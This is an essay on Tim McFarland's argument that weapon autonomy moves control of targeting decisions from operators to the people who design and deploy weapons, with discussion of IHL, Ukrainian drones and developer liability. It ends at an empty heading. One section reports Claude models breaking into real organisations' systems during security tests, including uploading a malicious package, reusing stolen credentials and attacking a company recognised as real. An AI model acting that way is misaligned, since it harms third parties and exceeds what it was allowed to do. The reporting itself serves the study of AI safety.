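# Tim McFarland on weapon autonomy as a change in how people control weapons

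## What McFarland means by weapon autonomy

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can perform some of its functions, above all selecting and attacking targets, without an operator's input at the time. Navies have relied on such guns against incoming missiles for decades. Diplomats, campaigners and lawyers have long disputed whether a treaty should restrict or ban newer weapons, and much of that dispute depends on whether people or the weapon itself should be described as deciding to fire. Tim McFarland, an Australian legal scholar, holds that people decide. On his account, making a weapon autonomous changes which people control it, when and how, because some control moves from the operator in the field to the people who design, program and deploy the weapon.

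McFarland is a Research Fellow at the TC Beirne School of Law in Brisbane, according to the University of Queensland's *Dr Tim McFarland*. He has degrees in engineering and economics and a doctorate from Melbourne Law School. Before turning to research, he worked in information technology and for the Australian Red Cross.

McFarland's main statement of the view is a 2015 article in the International Review of the Red Cross, *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*, which the journal put online in March 2016. In 2018 he published a short post, "Autonomous weapons and human control", on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. He followed it with a book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), and a chapter, "The Concept of Autonomy", in Liivoja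 and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). A 2022 article discusses the minimum level of human intervention in an attack. The book's main conclusion is that the law "presents no impenetrable barriers" to the continued development and use of these weapons, a line Westphal quotes at the head of a review, *Tim McFarland, Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*. Campaigners for a ban reject that conclusion, so we should be careful about the definition McFarland starts from.

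### The law an attacker must follow

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. Its rules on attacks appear most fully in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under the precautions in Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit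 its use in some or all circumstances, a check known as weapons review. The drafters plainly had people in mind. Proportionality requires someone to judge the expected harm and the anticipated advantage, and it is less obvious who does this when a weapon fires without an operator's command.

### The killer robot framing

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before armies fielded them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began the next year. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a defence of these weapons, the Copenhagen law professor Heller collected examples of how their opponents describe them. The Campaign speaks of "handing over life and death decision-making to machines". Human Rights Watch suggested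 in 2015 that for some legal purposes such a weapon would be "more akin to a human soldier than to an inanimate weapon". Armin Krishnan went further in the book *Killer Robots*, and thought that the ability to decide to kill might raise the weapon from an object to "a subject capable of morally meaningful action".

People still talk this way. The phrase "killer robots" appears in the titles of Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and Overton's *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (2026), which laments thirteen years of United Nations talks without binding rules. A December 2026 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog is titled *Machines should not make life and death decisions*. But part of the case for a treaty does not depend on this language. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons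 Threat* (2026) warns that inaction would leave civilians exposed to rapidly advancing military technologies, and one can share that worry without thinking that a machine decides anything.

McFarland mainly criticizes lawyers. In the 2021 chapter, he cites Markus Wagner, who called autonomous systems "independent" in a 2011 article, and Gary Marchant and colleagues, who wrote in the same year of systems operating "without human control". He says both descriptions are incorrect because people still shape what the systems do.

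### Autonomy as reduced interaction

The word "autonomous" came into this field from engineers, and McFarland begins with their usage. He cites Goodrich and Schultz, two researchers on human–robot interaction, who describe a highly autonomous system as one that can be "neglected for a long period of time without interaction". McFarland defines autonomy more generally, as a system's ability to do its assigned task with less operator interaction than a manual system would need.

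For McFarland, autonomy is a matter of degree. A thermostat has a little, and so does a land mine, which some writers describe as selecting its victims with a pressure sensor. McFarland rejects the common practice of sorting machines into "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" classes, partly because authors draw the lines in different places, and partly because one system may need close attention for one function and none for another. He grants that in practice nobody calls a thermostat autonomous. People keep the word for systems that work in complicated or uncertain surroundings, where no one can foresee each step the system will take. Those are the systems that interest regulators.

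McFarland's definition implies only that the operator is less directly involved in some part of the task, or no longer directly involved in it at all. It doesn't imply that the weapon will do its job better, worse or any differently than a human crew would. Engineers may well want more speed or precision, but these are separate features. For example, a remotely piloted aircraft can stay over an area for a very long time while a pilot on the ground flies it by hand. McFarland argues that a lawyer who attributes this persistence to autonomy is examining the wrong thing.

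If autonomy is reduced interaction, it changes the relationship between operator and weapon but does not end it. McFarland (2020) makes this claim about machines and their operators in *Understanding Weapon Autonomy*, the third chapter of the book, and bases it on the argument that a program written in advance is itself a form of human control.

McFarland denies that the machine becomes a decision-maker in its own right. He writes that machines are not subjects of IHL, and he sees only a remote possibility that they will become so. He does accept that software takes over the operator's place and displaces military personnel from roles which the makers of IHL assumed people would fill. In the 2015 article, he locates the legal difficulty in systems programmed to "make decisions" that the law regulates, with control of those decisions, and responsibility for them, passing to the people who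 develop and deploy the system. He explains in a footnote that a computer "decides" when it initiates an action according to its programming and not on an operator's command, and that he does not mean a human-like ability. He also allows that there may be limits to how well the rules of IHL can regulate the altered relationship between soldiers and their weapons.

McFarland's disagreement with Wagner and with Marchant and colleagues is therefore partly about wording. In an engineering definition he quotes from Lin, Bekey and Abney, an autonomous machine operates "without any form of external control", and he advises readers to take "external control" to mean interaction with an operator. Read the same way, the lawyers' phrase "without human control" means "without live human control", which he would accept. The disagreement is substantive only when someone draws a legal conclusion from the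 phrase, for instance that nobody can answer for an attack because nobody controlled it.

McFarland's own wording has also changed. In 2015 he presented autonomy as being about the relationship between a machine and its operator. In the 2021 chapter he calls it a property of a technological system that "primarily affects the relationship" between system and operator. Yet the chapter's section "Autonomy as a Property of a System" closes with a passage from the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the US Department of Defense, warning against viewing autonomy as an intrinsic property of a vehicle in isolation. The two wordings fit together if the property is a capacity that engineers build in and the relationship is what results when a crew uses it. Both are consistent with his denial that the machine decides. The difference could matter a little in a weapons review, because an inspector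 can test a capacity in a workshop but must know how a navy intends to use the weapon to assess the relationship.

### Three definitions applied to one gun

A warship's crew can set the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun used as a last defence against missiles, to find, track and fire on incoming objects unless someone stops it.

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2023 edition of the department's directive, which Heller quotes, expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. The gun therefore qualifies even when a sailor is standing by to stop it.

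In its 2021 position, the ICRC also describes weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention, but it puts more emphasis on what triggers them. The weapon fires when a reading from its sensors matches a general target profile. Heller quotes a 2018 ICRC paper saying that the user therefore does not know exactly which target the weapon will attack, or where or when. In the case of the Phalanx, the ICRC's account emphasizes the radar return that triggers the burst and what the crew did not know when it switched the gun on.

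McFarland's definition is about the work the sailors no longer do. To apply it, one compares the gun with a hand-operated one at each step: searching, tracking, aiming and firing. If the crew changes the setting so that a sailor must approve each burst, the ICRC's description no longer fits the gun. The American description may still fit, depending on how much weight one gives to the word "can". For McFarland, the gun has lost some of its autonomy but kept the rest, because software still searches, tracks and aims.

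Each definition suits a different job. An official applying a treaty or a procurement rule needs to know whether a weapon is covered, and a definition that gives some autonomy to a thermostat doesn't help with that. McFarland's definition is more useful to a lawyer trying to find out who did what in an attack, because it treats each function separately. But it has a weakness, which is that it relies on a comparison with "a manual system". Engineers often automate a task because people are too slow for it, as McFarland observes, and a crew with a hand-aimed gun could hardly stop a modern anti-ship missile. In such cases there is no real manual system to compare with. One can still list the tasks a person would have had to perform, but it is hard to say how much less interaction there is.

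### Whether critics must believe that machines decide

Heller uses McFarland's description to answer moral objections to autonomous weapons. He argues that people who say only a human can ethically decide to kill are anthropomorphising the weapon, because they assume it decides in something like the way a human does. In his view, the weapon executes targeting rules that people gave it, and when it kills, the human who decided to kill is whoever chose which kinds of people and objects it would attack. In support he quotes McFarland at length, including the statement that even a machine without a fixed response to every situation is "just an instrument of the will of its developers" and of those who employ it. (Heller's footnote credits the 2020 book, but the page number, 1328, belongs to the 2015 article.) Heller concedes that the user of an autonomous weapon often chooses a general class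 of targets over a wide area rather than a particular target, but he answers that armed forces have long done this. For example, the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, attacks any submarine within its range.

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist of war Neil Renic, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, object that this misses what critics are saying. They write that critics already understand the difference between weapon autonomy and free will, and that their criticism need not presume free will. Critics worry that a machine is taking over a role that until now rested on human judgement. Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming a system in advance, when nobody can know exactly what it will do, is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. They also think the torpedo is a poor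 precedent, because the weapons that worry critics most will use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters.

This is a good reply to Heller, who does treat the correction about machine agency as disposing of the moral objection, but it is weaker against McFarland. He argues that certain authors misdescribe the machine, and even if a more careful critic can avoid that mistake, Wagner, Krishnan and Human Rights Watch may still have made it. The mistake is also hard to avoid. Schwarz and Renic themselves write that machines must not be "empowered with the human decision" to identify specific targets, as if a machine could receive that decision. McFarland also says that people are displaced from a role, so the two sides disagree less about the facts than the tone of the debate suggests.

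A case from Ukraine illustrates their separate doubt about timing. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut two years earlier and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in this way. AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area. McFarland's description fits this case well. People chose the field, launched the drones and expected whoever was there to die, so it would be odd to say that the drones had decided on the attack. But as the attack is described, nobody looked at the two soldiers before they died and judged whether either was wounded or trying to surrender, in which case IHL would have protected them. A definition of autonomy cannot settle whether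 a decision about a field also counts as the decision about the people in it. In a footnote to the 2015 article, McFarland acknowledges that his account may raise further questions about what constitutes a "decision" for the purposes of legal analysis.

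## How to describe who controls a weapon

Before a lawyer can say whether choosing a field amounts to choosing the people in it, someone has to establish what each person did and what they left to software. The word "autonomous" doesn't help much with that. At the end of his 2021 chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga, McFarland suggests that lawyers instead directly relate what the people and the software do to the conduct that the law regulates. That requires describing how the weapon is controlled, and he takes the method for doing so from engineering.

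### The weapon and its controller

Control engineers divide a machine into a plant, which does the physical work, and a controller, which directs it. In a steam engine fitted with James Watt's governor of about 1788, the engine is the plant and the governor is the controller. The governor is a pair of spinning weights linked to the steam valve. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and close the valve until the speed falls. If an attendant worked the valve by hand instead, the attendant would be the controller.

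In a weapon, the plant is the gun, or the aircraft and its missiles. A sailor who aims a gun by hand is its controller. An autonomous weapon may use the same gun, but its controller is essentially a specialised computer, as McFarland explains in the 2018 post on the ICRC blog. The computer takes in information from sensors, operators and perhaps other systems, processes it, and sends instructions to the weapon.

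A controller repeatedly compares its sensor readings with its goal and acts to reduce the difference. Military officers know a similar cycle as "observe, orient, decide, act", a phrase from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A person or software can do each part. When a pilot flies an armed drone remotely, the camera helps with observing and the pilot does the rest. Adding software that marks vehicles in the video would take over some of the orienting but leave the pilot to decide. The Phalanx gun, in its automatic setting, goes through the whole cycle while a sailor watches.

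This cycle begins only when the weapon is switched on, and people exercise much of their control before then. McFarland quotes the weapons lawyer William Boothby on what people would do before an autonomous aircraft attacked anything. Someone decides where and when the aircraft will search and where it may loiter. Whoever fuels it limits how long it can stay in the air. Planners choose the weapons and fuses, and they or the designers set how closely an object must resemble a target before the software treats it as one.

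Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, is an extreme case because people exercised a great deal of control over it, nearly all of it before the attack. Its makers expected to have no internet connection to the worm, so they put all its logic in the code. Researchers at the security company Symantec thought the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting managers, quality-assurance staff and others. The attackers also needed the plant's design documents and a copy of its equipment for testing.

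A description that covers only the weapon may also miss part of how an attack is controlled. In the 2020 book, McFarland expects autonomous functions to spread to systems that only support combat. If software on a reconnaissance drone picks out a building, and a crew then shells it with an entirely manual gun, software has still done part of the targeting.

### Degree, function and circumstance

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, drew up a scale of ten levels for dividing a job between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything until handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it also recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action, which the person may or may not take. At level 5 it acts if the person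 approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 up the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in whether it reports back. At level 10 it also determines whether to do the job.

McFarland treats levels like these as points on a continuum, since human control can vary within a single level. A crew with a minute to stop an attack and a crew with half a second are both at level 6, but only the first has much chance of using its veto.

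A single number also can't describe a whole weapon, because its functions may have different levels of autonomy. An aircraft might navigate without help, search an area and report what it finds, suggest an identification to the operator, and release a bomb only on command. McFarland gives the example of a cyber weapon that locates targets by itself but needs a person's approval before attacking them. He cites the Defense Science Board's observation that a system can be at more than one level at once.

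The division of work can also change during a mission. Software that normally runs unassisted might refer an unexpected problem to its operator. Losing the radio link has the opposite effect, because nobody can then give live commands. The weapon's developers and planners chose beforehand whether it would go home, circle, crash or carry on with the attack, so the description should include that choice.

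This variation is one reason why McFarland rejects the split between "automated" and "autonomous" weapons. Another is that human interaction and system complexity vary separately, so any single set of classes captures only one of them. A land mine is very simple and needs nobody once it is laid, while software that drafts target lists may be very complicated even though an officer checks every line. Engineers don't distinguish between the two words either. McFarland quotes a survey of cyber security tools that applies both to the same systems in a single sentence.

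### A Ukrainian drone, stage by stage

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, a small onboard computer for first-person-view drones, which are cheap attack drones that a pilot flies through a camera feed. Russian jamming often cuts the connection on the final approach. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reported that Ukraine's forces were already using the company's products, which steered the drone for the last 500 metres of a flight and added only 10–20% to the cost of a mission. A year later, DroneXL (2026) described a drone whose pilot can designate a target from up to 1,000 metres away, even a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. The drone then locks on and completes the strike, even if it loses contact with the pilot.

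The US military divides targeting into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The following people control this drone.

| Stage | Who supplies the control | When |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The pilot, searching through the camera | Live |
| Fix (locate and identify) | The pilot | Live |
| Track | The pilot until lock-on, then the developers, through their software | Live, then in advance |
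| Target (commit to the attack) | The pilot, by designating the target | Live, up to 1,000 metres out |
| Engage | The developers, through software that steers the drone | In advance |
| Assess | Other observers, since the strike destroys the drone | Afterwards |

Even this table is a simplification, because who does the tracking can depend partly on the setting selected. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* lists three settings for the TFL-1: manual tracking, AI targeting, and a neural-network mode tuned for armoured vehicles.

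The company calls this "Level 1 autonomy", which is unrelated to level 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. According to UNITED24 Media, the company plans to start with terminal guidance and bombing, then add navigation without satellite signals, and later take-off, landing and swarming. Its levels therefore mostly reflect how many functions are automated. The TFL-1 takes over only one function, but for that function it is already near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because once the link is gone the computer does all the steering and can't report to anybody. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, and the pilot can't call it off during that time.

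By contrast, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten drones near Bakhmut cut their communications link, then searched and attacked without any human input. Kyiv has not confirmed this. Gerald Mako, who wrote the article, concludes that the test "shifts that final decision to the machine itself".

If the report is accurate, all of the pilot's entries in the table go to the software. But a commander still chose the area and the hour, and someone decided what the AI would treat as a target. A lawyer would most want to know what counted as a target, and Mako's phrase leaves that out. It would fit a program that looked for tanks or one that looked for anything warm. Mako also raises two practical difficulties. Such drones may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators might never be able to reconstruct how they were controlled.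 And a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after an army takes delivery, so any description needs a date.

### "Autonomous control is human control"

McFarland writes in the 2018 post that "autonomous control is human control". This answers a critic who accepts the whole table but could still object that nobody is in control during the last 500 metres. A computer can only run its stored program, which people wrote, and it can't choose to skip an instruction. So, barring malfunctions and interference, whatever the weapon does carries out decisions that people made earlier. In McFarland's view, a commander who picks an autonomous weapon over a manual one is choosing a decision process that people specified in advance over a decision that a person makes at the time.

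In the 2015 article, McFarland imagines a drone that fires if its camera image matches an insurgent on a list with a probability above 95%, and otherwise keeps searching. He says the developers selected the target when they wrote the list and the conditions for an attack, even though to an onlooker the drone seems to pick out a man and shoot him.

He is right about who set the criteria, but it is less clear how much of the result those people controlled. Suppose the software recognises 95% of the people on the list and wrongly matches 1% of everyone else. In a town of 10,000 people, ten of whom are on the list, it would match about 110 people, and only nine or ten of them would be insurgents. In a camp of twenty people that included the same ten insurgents, it would make almost no mistakes. (A developer could try to build the share of insurgents into the 95% figure, but would then have to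 know in advance where the drone would fly.) The program is the same in both places, so most of the difference comes from whoever sends the drone to the town or to the camp, and that person can't choose well without knowing the error rates.

McFarland's account allows for this, since he writes that operators of autonomous weapons may make "broader, more policy-like decisions" and rely on software to apply them to individual targets. But one reader of the post asked whether a programmer's choice of software design corresponds to the system's assessment that a particular object is a military objective, and in the town the two would correspond rather badly.

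### Software that learns

A person wrote the 95% figure, but the part of the program that matches faces has to learn what a face looks like from examples, because nobody writes that down. The 2021 chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga extends McFarland's argument to software that learns this way.

McFarland begins with adaptive software, which adjusts itself by a rule that engineers have written. Some radars, for example, adjust to changes in background noise to keep the rate of false alarms constant. The engineers may not know the radar's exact settings at a given moment, but they chose how it determines them. When a task is too complicated for such a rule, engineers train the software on examples of situations and the desired responses, and it generalises from those. Some systems also keep learning after they enter service. McFarland argues that in all these cases people intended the system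 to produce new rules. The learning process, he writes, "must be considered to represent the operator's intent".

This works well for the radar because the engineers can state exactly what they want and the software adjusts itself to that. Training conveys an intention less precisely, since many different rules may fit the same examples. If every tank in the training photographs stands on snow, the software can get a perfect score by detecting snow, which nobody intended even though everyone involved intended the training. Lawyers also use "must be considered" to attribute an intention to someone, which they can do without showing that the person had it.

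McFarland is also somewhat unclear about whose intention is involved. In the body of the chapter, he says the learning process represents the operator's intent, but in the conclusion he says the developers intended new rules to be generated. Operators and developers are often different people, and the soldier who launches a drone may know nothing about the photographs used to train it. This ambiguity is a problem because his account is meant to establish who controls a weapon.

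A reader of the 2018 post had already objected that programmers might control the machine until it learned something, but could hardly anticipate what it would learn. McFarland replied that developers would have to restrict what a weapon could learn, and validate and verify the learning software "just like any other program", so that whatever it learned stayed within legal and ethical limits. He left open whether developers must foresee every change or only keep the behaviour within bounds. He also left open whether a state must repeat its legal review each time the weapon learns something significant, or review the learning process once. He agreed that the answers could change the debate.

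In the next chapter of the 2021 volume, Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology, objects to McFarland's remark that people tend to call a system autonomous when they can't foresee its exact steps. Tammet says people can't foresee the exact steps of most non-trivial automated systems, because nearly all contain bugs and nobody can predict all the data they will receive.

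As a point about terminology, this suits McFarland, who doesn't want a sharp line anyway. It also partly answers the reader, since we don't normally think a bank has lost control of its payment system just because nobody can foresee its every step. But bugs are a problem for the argument from authorship. People wrote every line of a buggy program, and the computer executes it exactly as written, but the result is still something nobody wanted. McFarland sets malfunctions aside, but many bugs are malfunctions only in the sense that nobody intended their effects. So the fact that a human wrote the program isn't enough to show that a human controls the outcome.

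### Whether developers can bound what software learns

McFarland's reply to the reader depends on developers being able to limit learned behaviour and check those limits in advance. Some of the best recent evidence on this comes from language models, which are not weapons but which their makers test at length before release. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and changed its explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

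In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

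Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for simulated ones. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

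The incidents partly support McFarland. The models kept to the exercise that people had set them, and Anthropic found no other goals. People trained the models, wrote the instructions and misconfigured the network, so an investigator would find plenty of human control exercised in advance. But the incidents count more heavily against the idea that developers can verify a learning system like any other program. Anthropic's testing before release had not warned of misbehaviour this serious, and its researchers could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in the training. They say that building tests that give a representative picture of how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

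A weapon's software may be easier to check than these general-purpose models, which were running without their usual safeguards on a task of breaking into computers. Steering a drone towards a vehicle that a pilot has already designated is a far narrower job, and developers can test it under most of the conditions that matter. Software that searches a field and identifies people is harder to test, because those people will behave in ways the developers didn't think of, sometimes on purpose.

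Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as planned. That limit would have held regardless of what the models had learned. Weapons can have such limits too, such as a small fuel tank, a short range or being used only in an empty stretch of sea.

Knowing that humans wrote the process tells an investigator that there are people to look for, and roughly where, but it does not show that humans control the result. Showing that requires evidence that somebody tested what the software does in conditions like those of the attack, or confined the weapon so that its mistakes would do little harm. McFarland comes close to accepting this in another reply under the 2018 post. Asked about computer chips that might learn with little human input, he answered that armed forces would have to use such capabilities only to the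 extent that legal and ethical constraints could still be satisfied. A particular weapon can fail to meet that condition. With the TFL-1, the pilot's choice of target and the short final flight go some way towards meeting it. With the swarm near Bakhmut, the limit that Kokhanovskyy described was the selected area, which does not protect a person inside it.

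## How to find which legal decisions have moved, and to whom

IHL barely regulates most of what a weapon's software does, such as holding a drone's altitude, but it has many rules about whom the drone may attack. In the 2015 article, McFarland therefore expects legal difficulty where autonomy affects a decision that IHL regulates. Once a lawyer knows who supplies each part of the control, the next step is to identify which of these regulated decisions software now makes.

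### Going through the decisions

In the 2020 book, McFarland takes a six-step targeting process from the lawyer Ian Henderson and considers autonomy at each step. The decisions that matter most are whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether to cancel the attack. A pilot whose drone carries the TFL-1 still decides whether the vehicle on the screen is a lawful target and whether too many civilians are near it, but nobody can cancel the attack once the link fails. By locking on, the pilot in effect accepts the risk that something in the last few seconds will make the attack unlawful.

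Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, describes an imaginary case in which more decisions have moved. An automatic gun guards a military base near a front line. Its makers programmed it to treat people as threats if they carry weapons, come within a set perimeter and show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings or keeping off the roads. One night, villagers fleeing an attack cross the fields towards the base. They carry machetes to protect themselves and don't respond to the base's lights and loudspeakers. In one version, the commander asks sentries to look, they confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises the gun to fire. In the other, the gun fires without asking.

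In the second version, the people who wrote the criteria decided whether the villagers are a lawful target. Those criteria don't cover bystanders, so either someone judged beforehand that no civilians would be near the perimeter or nobody considered excessive harm. The commander could have cancelled the attack only if there was a way to stop the gun and enough time to use it.

A decision can also move while a person still formally makes it. Marta Bo's *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that nominates people as targets in Gaza. It quotes a report in +972 Magazine in which a source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. An officer formally approved every strike, but the decision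 that a man was a fighter depended largely on what the software counted as evidence, which a lawyer who looked only at the approvals would miss.

### How a decision changes when it moves

McFarland finds that when a decision moves from an operator to software, it becomes more general, and someone makes it earlier, relying on foresight instead of observation.

A sentry who looks at a man in a field decides about that man. The people who program the gun decide about everybody who will approach the base with something that looks like a weapon. They may do so months beforehand, when the village is still peaceful. And they can allow for refugees with machetes only if the possibility occurs to them, whereas a sentry might notice children in the group without having thought about refugees at all. (Pacholska's sentries do look, and still get it wrong. Observation only gives people a chance to notice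 what nobody predicted.)

Much can depend on a general decision, as with the face-matching weapon in the town. With the same error rates, 95% detection and 1% false matches (an illustration, not McFarland's figures), scanning 1,000 people, one of them a listed fighter, gives about ten false matches for each true one.

If someone sets a stricter threshold that cuts the false-match rate to 0.1% but also cuts detection to 70%, the weapon will make about ten false matches for every seven true ones and miss three fighters in ten. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the threshold determines how much doubt rules out an attack. A soldier judges that doubt one person at a time, whereas whoever sets the threshold makes a policy for every later encounter, including those in places they have never seen. That person may be an officer who approved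 the test results, or an engineer who picked a default value without thinking of it as a legal decision.

These changes weaken the causal link between one human choice and one attack. When a soldier shoots a man, the soldier's choice explains most of what happened. If the gun at the base kills the villagers without anyone firing it, their deaths depend on whoever classed avoiding the roads as hostile, whoever drew the perimeter and the commander who switched the gun on. A different choice by any of them might have saved the villagers, but none of them chose to shoot villagers. Reading the code afterwards may not help much. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) cites the observation by Marchant and colleagues that teams write programs with millions of lines, and no member knows the whole program.

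Courts often begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the accused person's conduct. Bo (2024) explains in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* that this test can include too many people and needs correcting in complicated cases. Bo suggests holding programmers responsible for risks that they could foresee and that it was their job to prevent. Someone who designed a poor recognition algorithm might be responsible for its mistakes, but not for those caused by someone else unforeseeably mislabelling the training data. This seems a sensible way to repair the causal link, though it makes much depend on job descriptions.

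### Whether better software would remove the objection

Some legal objections to autonomous weapons are really objections to bad software. To separate these from the rest, McFarland asks whether any legal objection would remain if the system performed as well as a comparable non-autonomous one.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) presents critics' argument that autonomous weapons cannot satisfy the rule of distinction because of their fundamental technical character, however well commanders use them. But if a weapon did tell civilians from fighters as well as soldiers do, the rule would give no reason to object to it. The objection is therefore about the current state of the technology, though it may still be decisive against a weapon that an army wants to use this year. Bo reports that many states recognise how hard it is to train a system to identify people who are wounded,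 surrendering or no longer taking part in the fighting.

It is also hard to show that a weapon performs "as well". Bo points out that we lack statistics on how often humans make targeting errors, and that there is no agreement on what error rate would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate.

Suppose IHL contained a rule that a human must control each attack. A weapon that attacked on its own would break this rule even if it never made a mistake, so McFarland's question would not remove the objection. People who object on this ground still have to find the rule in existing law or persuade states to adopt it, and accuracy figures won't help either side. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) raises another objection that better software would not remove: even if these weapons complied strictly with IHL, they could be at odds with the humanitarian ethos behind it. Soldiers, for example, sometimes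 spare an enemy whom the law would have let them kill.

Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, objects to this whole approach. Kalpouzos thinks legal scholars spend too much effort on whether new weapons are compatible with given rules, and too little on understanding law as something that can't be reduced to an algorithm. If they treat legal judgement as something a program could produce, law becomes "the handmaiden of mechanization". Kalpouzos also thinks a ban is unlikely to succeed and may be misdirected.

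McFarland's question is open to this criticism because it assumes that performance can be measured. For distinction it often can be, since an investigator can sometimes find out whether a dead man was a fighter. For proportionality, no later discovery can show whether the expected harm was "excessive" in relation to the advantage. Tests could show that software's decisions match those of experienced commanders, but not that the decisions are good. So the question works best for decisions whose answers can be checked, and a lawyer should be slow to rely on it for others.

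Given that limit, the 2020 book's finding of "no impenetrable barriers" in IHL is best read as a conclusion about a class of weapons. One can accept it and still find that an army would break the law by using a particular weapon in a particular town. Westphal adds that McFarland neither endorses nor opposes developing these weapons. Kalpouzos could reply that even a correct finding of compatibility leaves out what matters most about handing judgement to a program.

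### Whether developers can be liable for war crimes

In a 2014 article, McFarland and Tim McCormack examined whether criminal responsibility would follow if control moved to developers. According to McDougall's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (2019), they thought it unlikely that prosecutors could convict developers as accessories under current law.

One difficulty is timing, because a war crime has to take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, and developers usually finish their programming before the conflict starts. McFarland and McCormack also found that courts had not clearly recognised that a person can aid and abet a crime before it happens. They thought the mental element was the worst problem. A prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew of the eventual perpetrator's intention, knew that the work would help, and did it for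 that purpose, which would be true of few programmers. McFarland and McCormack suggested that states could extend the law to cover preparations made before a conflict and clarify the mental element for developers.

McDougall replies that these reforms would still leave a gap in liability, because an accessory can be guilty only if someone else committed the crime. If the operator honestly relied on the weapon, there may be no principal offender for the developer to have helped.

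The timing problem is probably less serious now than it was in 2014. Bo notes that programmers may write or update a weapon's software during a conflict, and may adjust its target parameters for a particular operation. The Fourth Law supplies its drone computers to an army in the middle of a war, so not all of their programming came before the conflict.

Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, also doubts that developers can be held liable for aiding and abetting, because it requires acts specifically directed at assisting a particular crime. Winter instead proposes joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed for people who share a criminal purpose. Its extended form can make members of the group liable for foreseeable crimes that were not part of the plan. This could cover developers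 who knowingly worked for a unit that was attacking civilians. But the doctrine still requires a shared criminal purpose, and Winter accepts that developers seldom have any motive to break IHL.

Some evidence from outside war suggests that blame does not always follow control. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars, driving in autonomous mode, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Uber and later charged the driver. Bo's 2025 reply to Heller cites similar findings from aviation, where automated systems took over more of the flying but responsibility still fell mainly on the pilot. A court that followed this pattern would convict whoever was nearest to the weapon, the opposite of what McFarland's account suggests.

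### Whether there may be nobody to convict

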